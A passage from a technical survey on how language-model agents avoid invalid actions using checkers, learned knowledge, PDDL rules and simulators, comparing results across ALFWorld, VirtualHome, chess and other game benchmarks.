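An older study compared knowledge that a model learned with rules that people wrote. Qiao, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Planning with World Knowledge Model*, trained two versions of the same small language model, one to act and one to supply knowledge. The knowledge model works at two levels. Before a task, it writes general advice, such as that an egg is most likely in the fridge and that the agent should find it before washing it. At every step, it also summarises the current situation. The system compares this summary with summaries from expert runs, retrieves the 3,000 most similar ones that followed the same previous action, and counts what the expert did next. It then chooses the action a with the highest value of

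γ × p_agent(a) + (1 − γ) × p_know(a)

where p_agent is the acting model's probability for the action, p_know is its share among the expert's next actions, and γ is a fixed weight between 0.4 and 0.7.

Suppose the agent has just reached the closed fridge and γ is 0.5. These numbers are invented:

| Action | Acting model | Expert records | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take potato | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
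| Open fridge | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.55 |

The records correct the agent's mistake here. But SayCan multiplies its scores, while this method averages them, so it can still choose an action that never appears in the records if the acting model favours that action strongly enough.

Qiao and colleagues compared this system with three other trained agents in ALFWorld. NAT and ETO learn from both failed and successful attempts, but get no added knowledge. KnowAgent's training examples include fixed, hand-written knowledge about actions. The table shows the share of games in which each agent made at least one invalid action.

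| Agent | Familiar rooms | Unseen rooms | Average steps, unseen rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAT | 45.7% | 50.0% | 23.4 |
| ETO | 34.3% | 36.6% | 22.3 |
| KnowAgent (hand-written) | 33.6% | 44.8% | 24.6 |
| World Knowledge Model (learned) | 32.9% | 29.9% | 17.9 |

In familiar rooms, the last three agents were within two games of each other. In the 134 games in unseen rooms, the agent with learned knowledge took invalid actions in 40 games, compared with 60 for the agent with hand-written knowledge. Qiao and colleagues conclude that learned knowledge, which adapts to each task, generalises better than fixed human knowledge.

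Hand-written rules may still be a good basis for an action checker. ALFWorld's preconditions are the same in every room, so a program that enforced them would work equally well in familiar and unseen rooms. KnowAgent's language model read the rules during training but could still break them, as the RPMS agent did in the hot-apple log.

The lead over ETO is also uncertain. If each step has the same probability r of being invalid, the share of games with at least one invalid action is

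1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

where n is the number of steps. Solving this for r gives about 2.0% per step for both the World Knowledge Model and ETO. The learned knowledge may therefore have shortened the games without making each action more likely to be valid. This is only a rough estimate, because invalid actions often come in loops.

### Zero by construction, zero on test play and a measured fall

In the system that Albinhassan and colleagues built, the number of invalid actions is zero by construction, because the token rule blocks every action that breaks the PDDL rules. Counting violations of those rules would only test the software for bugs. The informative measurement is how often the environment rejects an action that the rules allow.

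*Legal Is Not Good* has a purer case, because the game itself supplied the legal moves. Limiting the same two small models to that list cut the invalid share from 98% to zero, as it would for any model, even one that chose at random. The random player on the chess leaderboard also makes no invalid moves, so an invalid share of zero is not evidence that a language model understands the rules.

In AutoHarness, Lou and colleagues ran each finished program for 1,000 steps in each of ten new runs per game, and none made an illegal move in any of the 145 games. If the 10,000 steps per game are treated as independent trials, each program's illegal-move rate is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence (3/N for zero errors in N trials). This limit applies only to moves like those in the test, which the code proposed itself. When the language model proposed the moves and the code only checked them, as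 many as 3.4% were illegal in one game.

An agent can also avoid invalid actions throughout test play without any symbolic model. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning on a board game simple enough for a program to compute the best move. An illegal or unreadable move forfeited the game. The model forfeited 121 of 160 games before training and none of 154 after. By the same formula, the trained model's true forfeit rate could still be as high as 1.9%.

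OCM and the World Knowledge Model produced a measured drop in invalid actions. The language model can still act invalidly with these methods, so the number of invalid actions shows how much it uses the knowledge it receives. But the size of the drop depends on how often the agent acted invalidly before. An agent that makes illegal moves 1% of the time has little room to improve, and the same method could look much better with a weaker model.

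### Valid actions that a checker blocks

Counts of invalid actions cover only the actions that reach the environment, so they miss the valid ones that a checker blocks.

Althoubi's shell-command checker, for example, caught 95.8% of invalid commands but also rejected 10.0% of valid ones. Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, 12 of them invalid, to a checker with those error rates:

| | Passed | Blocked |
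|---|---|---|
| 12 invalid actions | 0.5 | 11.5 |
| 88 valid actions | 79.2 | 8.8 |

Invalid actions fall from 12% of proposed actions to 0.6% of executed actions, but more than two-fifths of the blocked actions would have worked. Blocking a valid action does little harm if the agent can easily do the same thing another way. If the blocked action is the only way to open the fridge, however, the agent cannot finish the task, and the invalid-action rate would not reveal the cause.

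The counts also usually exclude invalid proposals that a checker catches. The language model may keep making the same mistakes, each requiring another call, while the environment receives only legal actions.

### How the measures differ

Some studies count the share of actions that are invalid, while others count the share of episodes with at least one. These measures can differ widely. By the formula above, if 0.5% of move attempts are illegal, about 18% of 40-move chess games contain at least one illegal attempt. At 1.8%, about half do. The average number of invalid actions per task, used in the OCM study, also grows with the length of the task, and a few tasks in which the agent gets stuck in a loop can dominate it.

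Researchers also define invalid actions differently. *Can a Large Language Model play chess?*, another chess benchmark, reports "mistakes" per 1,000 moves, counting both illegal moves and replies that break the required format. Pleiss and colleagues count unreadable answers as illegal too. This most affects Claude Opus 4.6, which hit the answer's length limit in 200 of the 500 random placements. Excluding those answers lowers its illegal rate there from 72.0% to 54.3%. They also count ambiguous moves as illegal, such as one that doesn't specify which of two knights should move. *Game Arena* (2026), which describes Kaggle's contests between language models, lists ambiguous moves among the small variations that its chess software corrects. Game Arena also lets a model retry after an illegal move, and the model loses only if it uses up its retries, so a count of games lost this way leaves out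 most illegal moves.

Other measures combine invalid actions with inefficient ones. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* reports that 59.30% of the untrained model's actions in ALFWorld were "invalid or inefficient", but that only 43.2% were invalid during the collection of its training data. The two figures may come from different runs, but they suggest that a sizeable part of the 59.30% were valid but inefficient actions.

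### The results together

"Before" in this table means the closest comparison without the grounding or training being tested. The rows use different measures, so they can't be ranked against each other.

| Study | Type of grounding | Environment | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiao and colleagues | Learned knowledge, as advice and as a weight on each action | ALFWorld, unseen rooms | Games with at least one invalid action | 36.6% (ETO), 50.0% (NAT) | 29.9% |
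| KnowAgent, as tested by Qiao and colleagues | Hand-written action knowledge in the training examples | ALFWorld, unseen rooms | Games with at least one invalid action | 36.6% (ETO), 50.0% (NAT) | 44.8% |
| *Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* | Python classes and lessons that the agent reads | PlanCraft | Number of invalid actions | 33 without lessons, 6 without classes | 3 |
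| Raman and colleagues (CAPE) | Precondition check that names the unmet condition | VirtualHome | Plans that were not fully executable | 27.5% | 1.7% |
| Lou and colleagues (AutoHarness) | Checker written by a language model | 145 text games | Illegal share of moves in test play | – | 0% |
| Albinhassan and colleagues | PDDL rules that limit each token | ALFWorld, unseen rooms | Tasks that failed because of an action the simulator could not carry out | 14.9% (direct policy, 27B model) | 0 under the PDDL rules, by construction |
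| *Legal Is Not Good* | Choice limited to the game's legal moves | New strategy game | Invalid share of decisions | 98% | 0%, by construction |
| *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* | None (training to predict observations) | ALFWorld | Invalid or inefficient share of actions | 59.3% | 39.5% |
| *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* | None (reinforcement learning on single moves) | Simple board game | Games forfeited by an illegal or unreadable move | 121 of 160 | 0 of 154 |

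## Do fewer invalid actions mean more completed tasks?

Fewer invalid actions don't necessarily mean more completed tasks, because an agent can fail without attempting any or succeed after attempting several. A plan can meet three separate conditions: each action is allowed, the whole plan runs to the end, and the plan reaches the goal. The potato plan without the microwave step meets the first two but not the third. Conversely, an agent can attempt an invalid action by reaching into the closed fridge, get "Nothing happens", then open the door and go on to deliver a hot potato.

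### Mapping plans to commands the simulator accepts

Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, found that a plan can seem correct to people and still fail to run. They gave GPT-3 the name of a household task and one worked example, and asked for a plan. Ten people judged whether each plan would complete its task, and the VirtualHome simulator tested whether it ran. The judges accepted 77.9% of GPT-3's plans and 70.1% of plans written by people, but only 7.8% of GPT-3's plans ran.

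To fix this, the researchers mapped each step to a command that VirtualHome recognises:

1. The language model proposes several phrasings of the next step.
2. A smaller model compares the meaning of each phrase with all 47,522 commands.
3. The system picks the command closest in meaning, with a bonus for phrases the language model considers likely.
4. It adds that command to the prompt, so the next step follows from a command the simulator can parse.

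The system also chose the worked example to resemble the task at hand. The table includes Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code.

| Planner | Plans that ran | Plans judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, free text | 7.8% | 77.9% |
| GPT-3, mapped | 73.1% | 66.1% |
| Codex, free text | 18.1% | 64.9% |
| Codex, mapped | 78.6% | 54.9% |

Huang and colleagues traced the drop in correctness to two causes. Some steps, such as "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste", combine several actions and have no single matching command. Other plans stopped too early, partly because VirtualHome lacks some actions the tasks need and the system ends a plan when no command is close enough.

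The paper describes the result as a trade-off, but a plan is useful only if it is both executable and correct. Only 7.8% of GPT-3's free-text plans were executable, so at most that share met both conditions. After mapping, 73.1% were executable and judges rated 66.1% correct. If both figures cover the same plans, at least 39% met both conditions. That is at least five times the share before mapping, even though judges rated fewer of the mapped plans correct.

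The mapping also ignored the current state. A command counted as admissible if VirtualHome recognised it, whether or not it would work, so a plan could still include reaching into a closed fridge. *Generating Executable Action Plans with Environmentally-Aware Language Models* (2022) reports a method that raised both measures in VirtualHome, executability by 310% and correctness by 147% over an earlier baseline. Its correctness score came from the simulator's final state rather than human judges, so the two studies aren't directly comparable, but the result suggests that the trade-off is avoidable.

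A high share of executable plans can also be a poor sign of task success. GPT-2, a much weaker model than GPT-3, wrote executable plans 39.4% of the time, about five times the rate for GPT-3's free-text plans. Most of them repeated the worked example, which was for a different task.

### Scoring the goal and the errors separately

Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Plan Right, Then Plan Tight*, built the distinction into their scoring. They describe each household task in BDDL, a notation that lists the objects, the starting facts and the goal, much like a PDDL problem file. A symbolic engine then goes through a plan one action at a time. If an action's preconditions hold, the engine updates the state. If they don't, it records an error and continues with the next action. At the end it gives two verdicts:

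- **Engine-Pass** means that the final state meets every goal condition, whatever errors occurred on the way.
- **Strict-Pass** means that the final state meets every goal condition and no action broke a precondition.

The difference between the two is the share of plans that nominally completed the task but contained at least one invalid action. The tests used two sets of tasks from the BEHAVIOR-1K household benchmark, with 194 episodes in the first and 200 in the second.

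| Model | Set 1: Engine-Pass | Set 1: Strict-Pass | Set 2: Engine-Pass | Set 2: Strict-Pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 83.0% | 77.3% | 87.0% | 72.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94.8% | 89.7% | 95.5% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.8% | 92.8% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.6% | 87.1% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3 8B after training | 97.3% | 97.3% | 95.2% | 94.0% |

On the second set, Qwen3 8B failed the strict test on 28% of episodes, including 15% of all episodes where invalid actions were the only problem. By contrast, Gemini 3.1 Pro made almost no invalid actions on the first set but still missed the goal in about one episode in eight, so an action checker could hardly have helped.

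The trained model in the last row learned from the engine's verdicts. First, a larger model wrote several plans for each training task, and the researchers trained Qwen3 8B on the shortest one that passed the strict test. This alone raised its Strict-Pass score on the first set from 77.3% to 92.3%. Reinforcement learning followed, with this reward for each plan:

(−0.5 + 2.5 × g) − 1 if any action broke a precondition + 0.5 if every goal condition holds

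where g is the share of goal conditions met. Smaller terms, left out here, cover the format and length of the answer. A plan that reaches the goal without errors earns 2.5, and one that reaches it with errors earns 1.5. A clean plan that meets half the conditions earns only 0.75, and a clean plan that achieves nothing earns −0.5. Shi and colleagues chose these weights to avoid a "conservatism trap", in which a model learns to avoid errors by attempting less. With this reward, an incomplete but clean plan beats a complete plan with errors only if it meets more than 80% of the goal conditions.

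Both scores rose during training, and the gap closed on the first set. But the reward combines the two signals, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the extra goal completion came from avoiding errors. The engine treats large steps as single actions, so a plan that passes could still fail on a robot.

### Chess with and without the list of legal moves

Chess makes the comparison easier because researchers can give a model the list of legal moves or withhold it while keeping everything else the same. In *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025), language models played complete games against an opponent that picks legal moves at random. On each turn, a model could request the board or the list of legal moves, or make a move. It lost if it failed three times in a row to produce a valid action, or went ten rounds of dialogue without moving.

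The researchers varied this setup for two reasoning models at low effort, with 30 games per setting. A win counts as 100 and a draw as 50.

| Setting | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: list on request | 61.7 | 73.3 |
| List always in the prompt | 68.3 | 93.3 |
| Board in compact notation, list on request | 63.3 | 95.0 |
| Board in compact notation, no list | 36.7 | 86.7 |

The version without the list also changed how the board was written, so the third row is the right comparison, as the appendix explains. Compared with that row, Grok 3 Mini dropped about 27 points without the list and o4-mini about 8. With 30 games each, the smaller drop could be chance. The paper's main text reports that o4-mini plays better without the list, but it compares that version with the standard setting.

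The second row probably overstates the value of the list, because the model also has one fewer request to make when the list is always in the prompt. Putting only the board in the prompt raised o4-mini's score by ten points, so a simpler interface helped by itself.

Invalid actions and other failures to follow the instructions ended 71.9% of the games played by models without special training in reasoning, so validity was the first obstacle for these models. But eliminating these failures would not have been enough to win. Qwen2.5-Max and GPT-4o lost no games this way, yet against an opponent that moves at random, Qwen2.5-Max won none and drew 96.7%, while GPT-4o won only 3.3%. Both could move legally for about 200 turns without finding a checkmate.

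Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *ChessArena*, had language models play chess against each other, some with a list of legal moves and some without. Five models played both ways under otherwise equal conditions, and all five were rated higher with the list, by 37 to 203 points. Each rating is uncertain enough that any one of these gaps could be chance, but they all go in the same direction. Even with the list, several models rated below a player that chose legal moves at random.

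The researchers also asked for one move in each of 1,000 positions from these games and compared it with the three best moves according to Stockfish, a strong chess program.

| Player | Legal, with list | Legal, no list | Top-three move, with list | Top-three move, no list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random legal moves | 100% | – | 14.8% | – |
| Qwen3 8B | 96.2% | 9.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 89.8% | 64.2% | 24.9% | 17.0% |
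| GPT-4.1 | 97.5% | 71.6% | 25.9% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.4% | 85.5% | 37.6% | 40.5% |
| o3 | 99.6% | 98.0% | 58.7% | 62.0% |

With the list, Qwen3 8B went from almost always breaking the rules to almost never breaking them, but it chose good moves only about as often as a random player. The three strongest models also made fewer illegal moves with the list, but they found a top move slightly less often.

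Liu and colleagues suggest that the list of legal moves can make a model analyse less. In one position, Qwen3 235B pushed a pawn without any analysis when given the list. Without it, the model compared five candidate moves and developed a bishop, which the researchers consider better. They give examples of the same behaviour in other models without special reasoning training, but no count. The averages suggest that the effect is limited, because Qwen3 235B found top moves more often with the list. GPT-4.1 found them less often with the list, but its moves were still better on average when illegal moves were counted as worthless. The estimated chance of winning from its moves was 20.5% above that of the average legal move with the list, and 6.2% above it without.

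### A perfect validity check when objects are out of sight

Unlike a chess player, who can see every piece, a household agent may know all the rules and still not know where the egg is. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, measured what a validity check and a belief state each contribute. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 14B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with two prompting methods, ReAct and ReflAct. In ReflAct, the model compares its current situation with the goal before each action. They ran each agent with neither addition, with a validity check, with a belief state it could query, and with both.

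In ALFWorld, the check used the learned rules from WALL-E. No such rules were available for ScienceWorld, so the simulator tested each proposed action, which made the check perfect. A rejected action did not use up a step. The agent received a general message that the action was invalid and could propose another.

On ScienceWorld, this perfect check alone did not improve the performance of Qwen3 14B with ReflAct. The agent did better with the belief state, and better still with both. The check can stop an agent from using a thermometer it isn't holding, but the agent may still not know which room the thermometer is in.

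The belief state starts with every place where the game could have put the target object, each equally likely. When the agent searches a place and doesn't find the object, that place's probability drops to zero and the others share what it had. For example, if an egg could be in eight places and the agent has searched two of them, the remaining six each go from 1/8 to 1/6. The agent can ask where the egg is without using a step, and gets the remaining places in order of probability.

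Kumar and colleagues report that the combination improved on the unaided agent in every case. To test whether the belief state served only as a memory, they tried a version that recorded everything the agent had seen but made no estimates about unseen objects. This version helped in some settings, but the full belief state was consistently better. They also changed ALFWorld so that objects appeared in some places much more often than in others. Agents that knew only the possible places eventually solved about as many tasks as agents that also knew the probabilities, but took more steps.

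In one logged task, Sonnet 4.6 had to heat an egg and put it in the garbage can, where the egg already was. With only the check, the agent made allowed moves to the fridge, countertops, shelves, cabinets, drawers and stove until it ran out of steps, though the game never puts eggs in some of those places. With the belief state, it looked in the more natural places first, asked again, and then found the egg.

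Part of this gain comes from information a real agent would not have, because the researchers took the list of possible places from the game's own placement rules. Chen and Chen's fixed script shows how valuable such knowledge is in ALFWorld. The check also had an unfair advantage, at least in ScienceWorld, so the comparison there is between two kinds of perfect help.

Sonnet 4.6 solved most ALFWorld and ScienceWorld tasks unaided, and help made it only slightly faster. It had more room to improve in BabyAI, a grid world where the agent sees only the cells in front of it. The belief state helped substantially there, but the check made little difference, probably because the model rarely attempted invalid actions.

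### Agents with a perfect simulator

An agent can use a simulator to see where an action leads, as well as to check whether the action is valid. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine vision-language models try any action in a simulator before taking it. The four tasks were crossing a frozen lake without falling in, navigating a scene, moving objects with a robot arm, and pushing boxes onto targets in the puzzle game Sokoban. The simulator was a copy of the environment, so its predictions were exact.

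| Model | Episodes in which it used the simulator | Success without access | Success with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-5 mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 53% | 40% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |

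Access to a perfect simulator lowered the average success rate of six models and raised that of only two, by one or two percentage points. Some gains on individual tasks were larger. GPT-5 went from 77% to 89% on the frozen lake and from 6% to 14% in Sokoban, where a wrong move can be impossible to undo. When agents had to simulate before acting, average success fell on every task. On separate questions about images, with a video generator as the simulator, five of the nine models used it less than 1% of the time, and access hardly changed their accuracy.

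Qian and colleagues identify three points at which agents go wrong: deciding what to simulate, interpreting the result, and acting on it. Agents often simulated only the move they had already chosen, which can confirm a mistake, instead of comparing several. In the interactive tasks, many agents kept simulating and replanning without making progress. The researchers used GPT-4o to help sort the cases, so the categories are approximate.

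Success also fell as the number of simulator calls rose, but harder episodes probably prompt more calls. Some of the losses may also have a simpler cause. The paper's procedure counts each simulated action toward a turn limit, so an agent that simulates a lot has fewer turns left to act.

The models in this study date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may use a simulator more sensibly, but the result still bears on how to build such a system. In the board-game agents of Lehrach and colleagues, a search program ran simulations before every move, whether or not a language model would have asked for them. Qian and colleagues let the language model decide whether to run a simulation, and most of the models decided badly.

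### When validity is the bottleneck

How much a checker can add depends largely on what the environment does after an invalid action. For example, an agent might propose an invalid action 5% of the time on a task that needs ten actions. If a single invalid action ends the attempt, the agent completes 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of its attempts, and a perfect checker would raise that to 100%. If an invalid action only wastes a turn, the agent needs 10 / 0.95, or about 10.5, turns on average, so a perfect checker saves about half a turn. This assumes that errors are independent. An agent that keeps repeating the rejected action can lose the whole episode in either case.

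The large gains therefore tend to come from settings that penalize invalid actions harshly. These include plans that run without feedback, like those in the 2022 VirtualHome study, and games that a player forfeits by making an illegal move. Weaker models also gain more, because they make more invalid actions and are worse at recovering from them. In ALFWorld, Llama 3.1 8B with ReAct improved with the validity check alone, and improved further when the belief state was added.

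In other settings, the agent mostly needs to find something, as in the ALFWorld failures that *SkillFM* describes, or to think further ahead, as in the Fifteen Puzzle, where the AutoHarness checker barely raised the reward.

The obstacles can also depend on each other, so it is hard to judge a checker by testing it alone. In ALFWorld, the token rule and tree search of Albinhassan and colleagues achieved far more together than either did alone. In ScienceWorld, Kumar and colleagues' perfect check did not help Qwen3 14B by itself, but it did once the agent also had a way to find things. Testing only the check would have led to the wrong conclusion that validity didn't matter there.

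## What happens when the symbolic model is wrong

A guarantee from a symbolic world model holds only if both the rules and the record of the current state are correct. The potato task shows what follows from each kind of error:

| Error | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing precondition | The rule for taking an object omits open(fridge) | The system approves reaching into the closed fridge |
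| False precondition | The rule for heating requires the potato to be inside the microwave | The system blocks a heat command that would work |
| Missing effect | The rule for taking an object does not delete hand-empty | The system approves a second pickup with a full hand |
| False fact | The record contains open(fridge), but the door is closed | A correct rule approves reaching into the closed fridge |
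| Missing fact | The record omits in(potato, fridge) | A correct rule blocks taking the potato |

Yuan and colleagues' hand-written manual warns against the mistake about heating.

### A missing rule that testing did not catch

Developers usually accept a code world model once it reproduces a sample of recorded moves. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) tested whether passing this check makes a program good enough for planning. The experiments used a chess-like game on a 5×5 board, in which a player wins by capturing the opponent's general. Aguilar Martín added a rule that if both generals are still alive after 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins, where the game would otherwise be a draw. In one measurement, 43% of games between search programs reached that limit, compared with 3% of games between random players. The rule produced a winner in 76 of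 3,000 random games, or about 2.5%.

GPT-5.4 mini then wrote the game as a program 20 times, from a description that left out the extra rule. Nine of the programs reproduced every move in their sample of random games, and none of those nine samples contained a game decided by the extra rule. Paired with MCTS, these nine programs scored 0.345 against an opponent that searched with the true rules, counting a draw as half a win. When both sides used the true rules, the score was 0.499.

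Programs written by a language model can contain other errors too, so Aguilar Martín isolated the effect of the missing rule with a hand-written program that was otherwise correct. It scored 0.404 over 2,400 games, against 0.495 for a fair baseline, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. Yet a program without the rule agreed with the true game on at least 98% of the states that its search visited. The rule matters only when the game reaches the limit with unequal pieces, which happens in less than 1% of those states, so omitting it hardly affects average accuracy. It does affect play, because the program counts such endings as draws and its search gives no value to being a piece ahead as the limit approaches.

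Aguilar Martín chose this rule because it is rare in random play and common in skilled play. Such rules were hard to find. Of five candidate rules for Connect Four, the three that strongly affected play each decided at least 12% of random games, so a small test on random games would have caught them. For tic-tac-toe, a check of all 5,478 reachable positions found no error that could affect a search. The risk of missing an error is greatest in games where skilled players reach positions that random players seldom see.

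### The probability that a test misses a rule

Aguilar Martín puts the risk into a formula:

danger = play cost × (1 − rarity)^N

Play cost is the drop in score that the missing rule causes, here 0.495 − 0.404 = 0.091. Rarity is the share of random games in which the rule takes effect, and N is the number of random games in the test. One random game fails to show the rule with probability 1 − rarity, so N independent games all fail to show it with probability (1 − rarity)^N. Multiplying by the play cost gives the expected loss from relying on the test. For a rarity of 2.5%:

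| Random games in the test (N) | Probability that the test misses the rule | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88% | 0.080 |
| 20 | 60% | 0.055 |
| 40 | 36% | 0.033 |
| 200 | 0.6% | 0.0006 |

The paper's own table uses a rounded play cost of 0.12, so its figures are about a third higher.

Lehrach and colleagues built their tests from five random games, which would usually miss a rule that takes effect in only 2.5% of games. Their language model also had the complete rules in English, so it did not rely on the tests alone. Random games are easy to generate, and 119 of them give a 95% chance of seeing such a rule at least once. For a rule that takes effect in one game in a thousand, the same chance requires about 3,000 games.

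The second factor in the formula is exact if the games are independent. The loss in play was measured in one game with one search method, and a different opponent might exploit the gap more or less. Aguilar Martín also proves that this loss cannot exceed the probability that the search uses the faulty part of the model during a game, so an error in rules the search never reaches does no harm.

### More examples did not restore the rule

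The formula covers only the case in which the test never reveals the rule. In these experiments, the language models did not add the rule even after a failed test revealed it. Aguilar Martín ran the writing and repair process 120 times with two sizes of GPT-5.4, drawing up to 200 new random games for each round of repairs, and none of the resulting programs contained the rule.

The experiment seemed partly to blame, because its error messages cut off before they gave the expected result, so the model rarely saw what it was supposed to reproduce. Aguilar Martín fixed this and ran 12 more attempts, with the correct winner printed next to the program's wrong one. All 12 programs still lacked the rule. In nine of them, the model had fixed everything else and was stuck at about 99.9% accuracy.

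The model also did not learn the rule from 54 real moves that demonstrated it. With 120 moves from artificial positions, the larger model's program got worse until it predicted only 0.4% of moves correctly. When the English description included the rule, the model coded it correctly on its first attempt. Aguilar Martín concludes that language models translate rules into code but do not infer missing ones from data.

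That conclusion is probably too broad. In ARC-AGI-3, OPINE-World's agents had no description of the rules, and their programs still reproduced nearly every effect they had observed. The agents used newer models and could choose their own experiments. Aguilar Martín's models also had a description that looked complete, and they may have relied on it over the data. In a small trial, Claude Sonnet identified the moves that didn't match but concluded that its program already agreed with the specification.

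### Testing with a competent player's games

In games with hidden information, a program also has to work out what the hidden part of the state could be. Aguilar Martín built a game called Beacon to test errors in this step. Each player has a secret type, 0 or 1. The players take turns choosing between two moves. The mover's type determines which move is safe, and the other move loses immediately. If both players make eight safe moves, each guesses the other's type, which the other's moves have revealed.

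Aguilar Martín wrote a program for Beacon whose only fault was inferring the wrong type in the guessing round. About one random game in 65,536 reaches that round. The program passed all 8,156 checks from 2,000 random games, then lost all 1,200 games it played. With the correct inference, every game was a draw.

Replacing one of the 2,000 random games with a game between competent players exposed the error. That game reached the guessing round, and four checks failed. Adding skilled games to the test also reveals the missing rule in the chess-like game, because accuracy falls below 100%, but this did not lead to a repair. The method requires a competent player and access to the real game. A tester who has neither can still search for rarely visited positions, but most games have too many to check them all.

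A variant of tic-tac-toe gives a more natural case than Beacon, an artificial game with an error that nobody would make by accident. The centre square is hidden from both players, but the description given to the language model did not mention this. The resulting program passed every test of how moves change the board, but showed players the correct view of the board only 2% of the time. Tests that compare complete states cannot catch this error, because what a player sees is not part of the state. The failure in gin rummy, by contrast, was visible because the program never passed its tests.

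### PDDL files that run but are wrong

Language models also make mistakes when they write PDDL, and a file that runs can still contain many of them. *Text2World* (Hu, Chen et al., 2025) measures whether a file runs and how correct it is separately, on 101 planning domains. The model receives an English description of the domain, its predicates and its actions, but has to work out the preconditions and effects. The benchmark first tests whether a standard program can read the file, then compares its contents with an expert's version using an F1 score, which is high only if the model includes most of the correct conditions and adds few wrong ones. A perfect match scores 100.

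*Agent2World* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) applies a team of language-model agents to the same benchmark. One agent searches the web for details missing from the description, a second writes the file, and two more test it, one with automatic checks and the other by trying to carry out tasks. The researchers argue that fixed validators miss faults that appear only in use, such as a goal that no sequence of actions can reach.

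| Model and method | Files that run | Preconditions (F1) | Effects (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, one attempt | 72.3% | 57.6 | 58.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1, up to three corrections of syntax errors | 89.1% | 65.0 | 67.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, one attempt | 45.5% | 33.9 | 34.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, Agent2World | 93.1% | 63.7 | 68.2 |

Files that don't run appear to score zero, so part of each F1 gain comes from having more files that run. Dividing the precondition score by the share of files that run gives a rough average for the working files. This average falls from about 80 to 73 for DeepSeek-R1 after the corrections, and from about 75 to 68 for GPT-4.1 mini with Agent2World. The additional working files contain more mistakes than the others and are probably from harder domains.

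F1 also penalises a correct rule that differs from the expert's wording, so some of these errors may be harmless. But Text2World reviewed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's errors by hand and found that most came from leaving out essential preconditions or effects. In nearly 10% of cases the model both left out necessary conditions and added superfluous ones. Scores improved when the English description spelled out the preconditions and effects, which fits Aguilar Martín's view that models translate rules better than they infer them. Both studies tested models well behind current ones, so the scores are out of date.

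Text2World tested whether a second language model could tell if generated PDDL files contained errors. The model was right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing.

### Repairing rules from execution

Running a plan gives better evidence about its rules than reading them. LODGE, a system that Kienle, Arenz and colleagues (2025), in *LODGE*, developed for robot tasks, writes the rules while it plans and corrects them in a simulator:

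1. A language model reads the instruction and the starting facts, then writes a set of actions with preconditions and effects, and a goal.
2. It proposes a plan. If an action is too large for any one of the robot's skills, the system breaks it down into smaller actions with rules of their own.
3. For each action that matches a skill, the system checks that the preconditions hold in the simulator, then runs the skill.
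4. It compares the facts that changed in the simulator with the effects that the rule predicted.
5. If there is a mismatch or an error message, another call to the language model decides whether the fault lies in the rule or in the choice of skill, and suggests a fix. The system returns to that point and plans again, up to 20 times per task.

Suppose the rule for picking up a knife fails to delete hand-empty. The rule then predicts that the hand is still empty after the pickup, but the simulator reports that it is full. This mismatch shows which rule is wrong and which effect it is missing, so only one line needs correcting.

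Kienle and colleagues tested LODGE on the household and logistics tasks of Guan and colleagues, using GPT-4.1 mini. For comparison, they also generated rules with Guan and colleagues' method, without the human corrections. On household tasks, those rules contained an average of 7.3 wrong preconditions and 1.3 wrong effects per task, compared with 0.8 and 0.2 for LODGE's rules.

| Method | Logistics tasks solved | Household tasks solved |
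|---|---|---|
| Language model plans alone | 1 of 21 | 3 of 24 |
| Language model plans, with simulator feedback | 17 of 21 | 13 of 24 |
| Classical planner with uncorrected rules | 0 of 21 | 0 of 24 |
| LODGE | 20 of 21 | 13 of 24 |

The uncorrected rules solved no tasks, often because of one simple mistake. Many had two predicates for the same property, such as appliance-on and appliance-off, but their actions changed only one. The recorded state could then contain both facts or neither, so the planner found no plan.

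Most of LODGE's advantage over the language model alone came from the simulator's feedback on its plans. A language model that got the same feedback but wrote no rules solved as many household tasks. The explicit rules help on later tasks, because corrections to them carry over. When LODGE kept its rules between tasks, the average number of replanning rounds on successful household tasks fell from 8 to 6.

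Search can also make a rule error worse, because a classical planner accepts any sequence of actions that the rules allow. A missing precondition can therefore create an invalid shortcut. If the heating rule omitted at(microwave), the shortest plan would heat the potato while the agent stood at the fridge. In the logistics tasks, GPT-4.1 mini solved 20 of 21 when it planned by itself and 15 when its prompt also included the classical planner's suggestion. The suggestion slightly helped the weaker GPT-4o mini. Kienle and colleagues attribute this to a weak model gaining more from the planner's help than it loses from the planner's shortcuts.

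LODGE relies on a simulator that can check whether each predicate holds. LODGE can't check predicates that the language model invents, and it misses an unnecessary precondition if that condition is true whenever the action runs.

### A false picture of the current state

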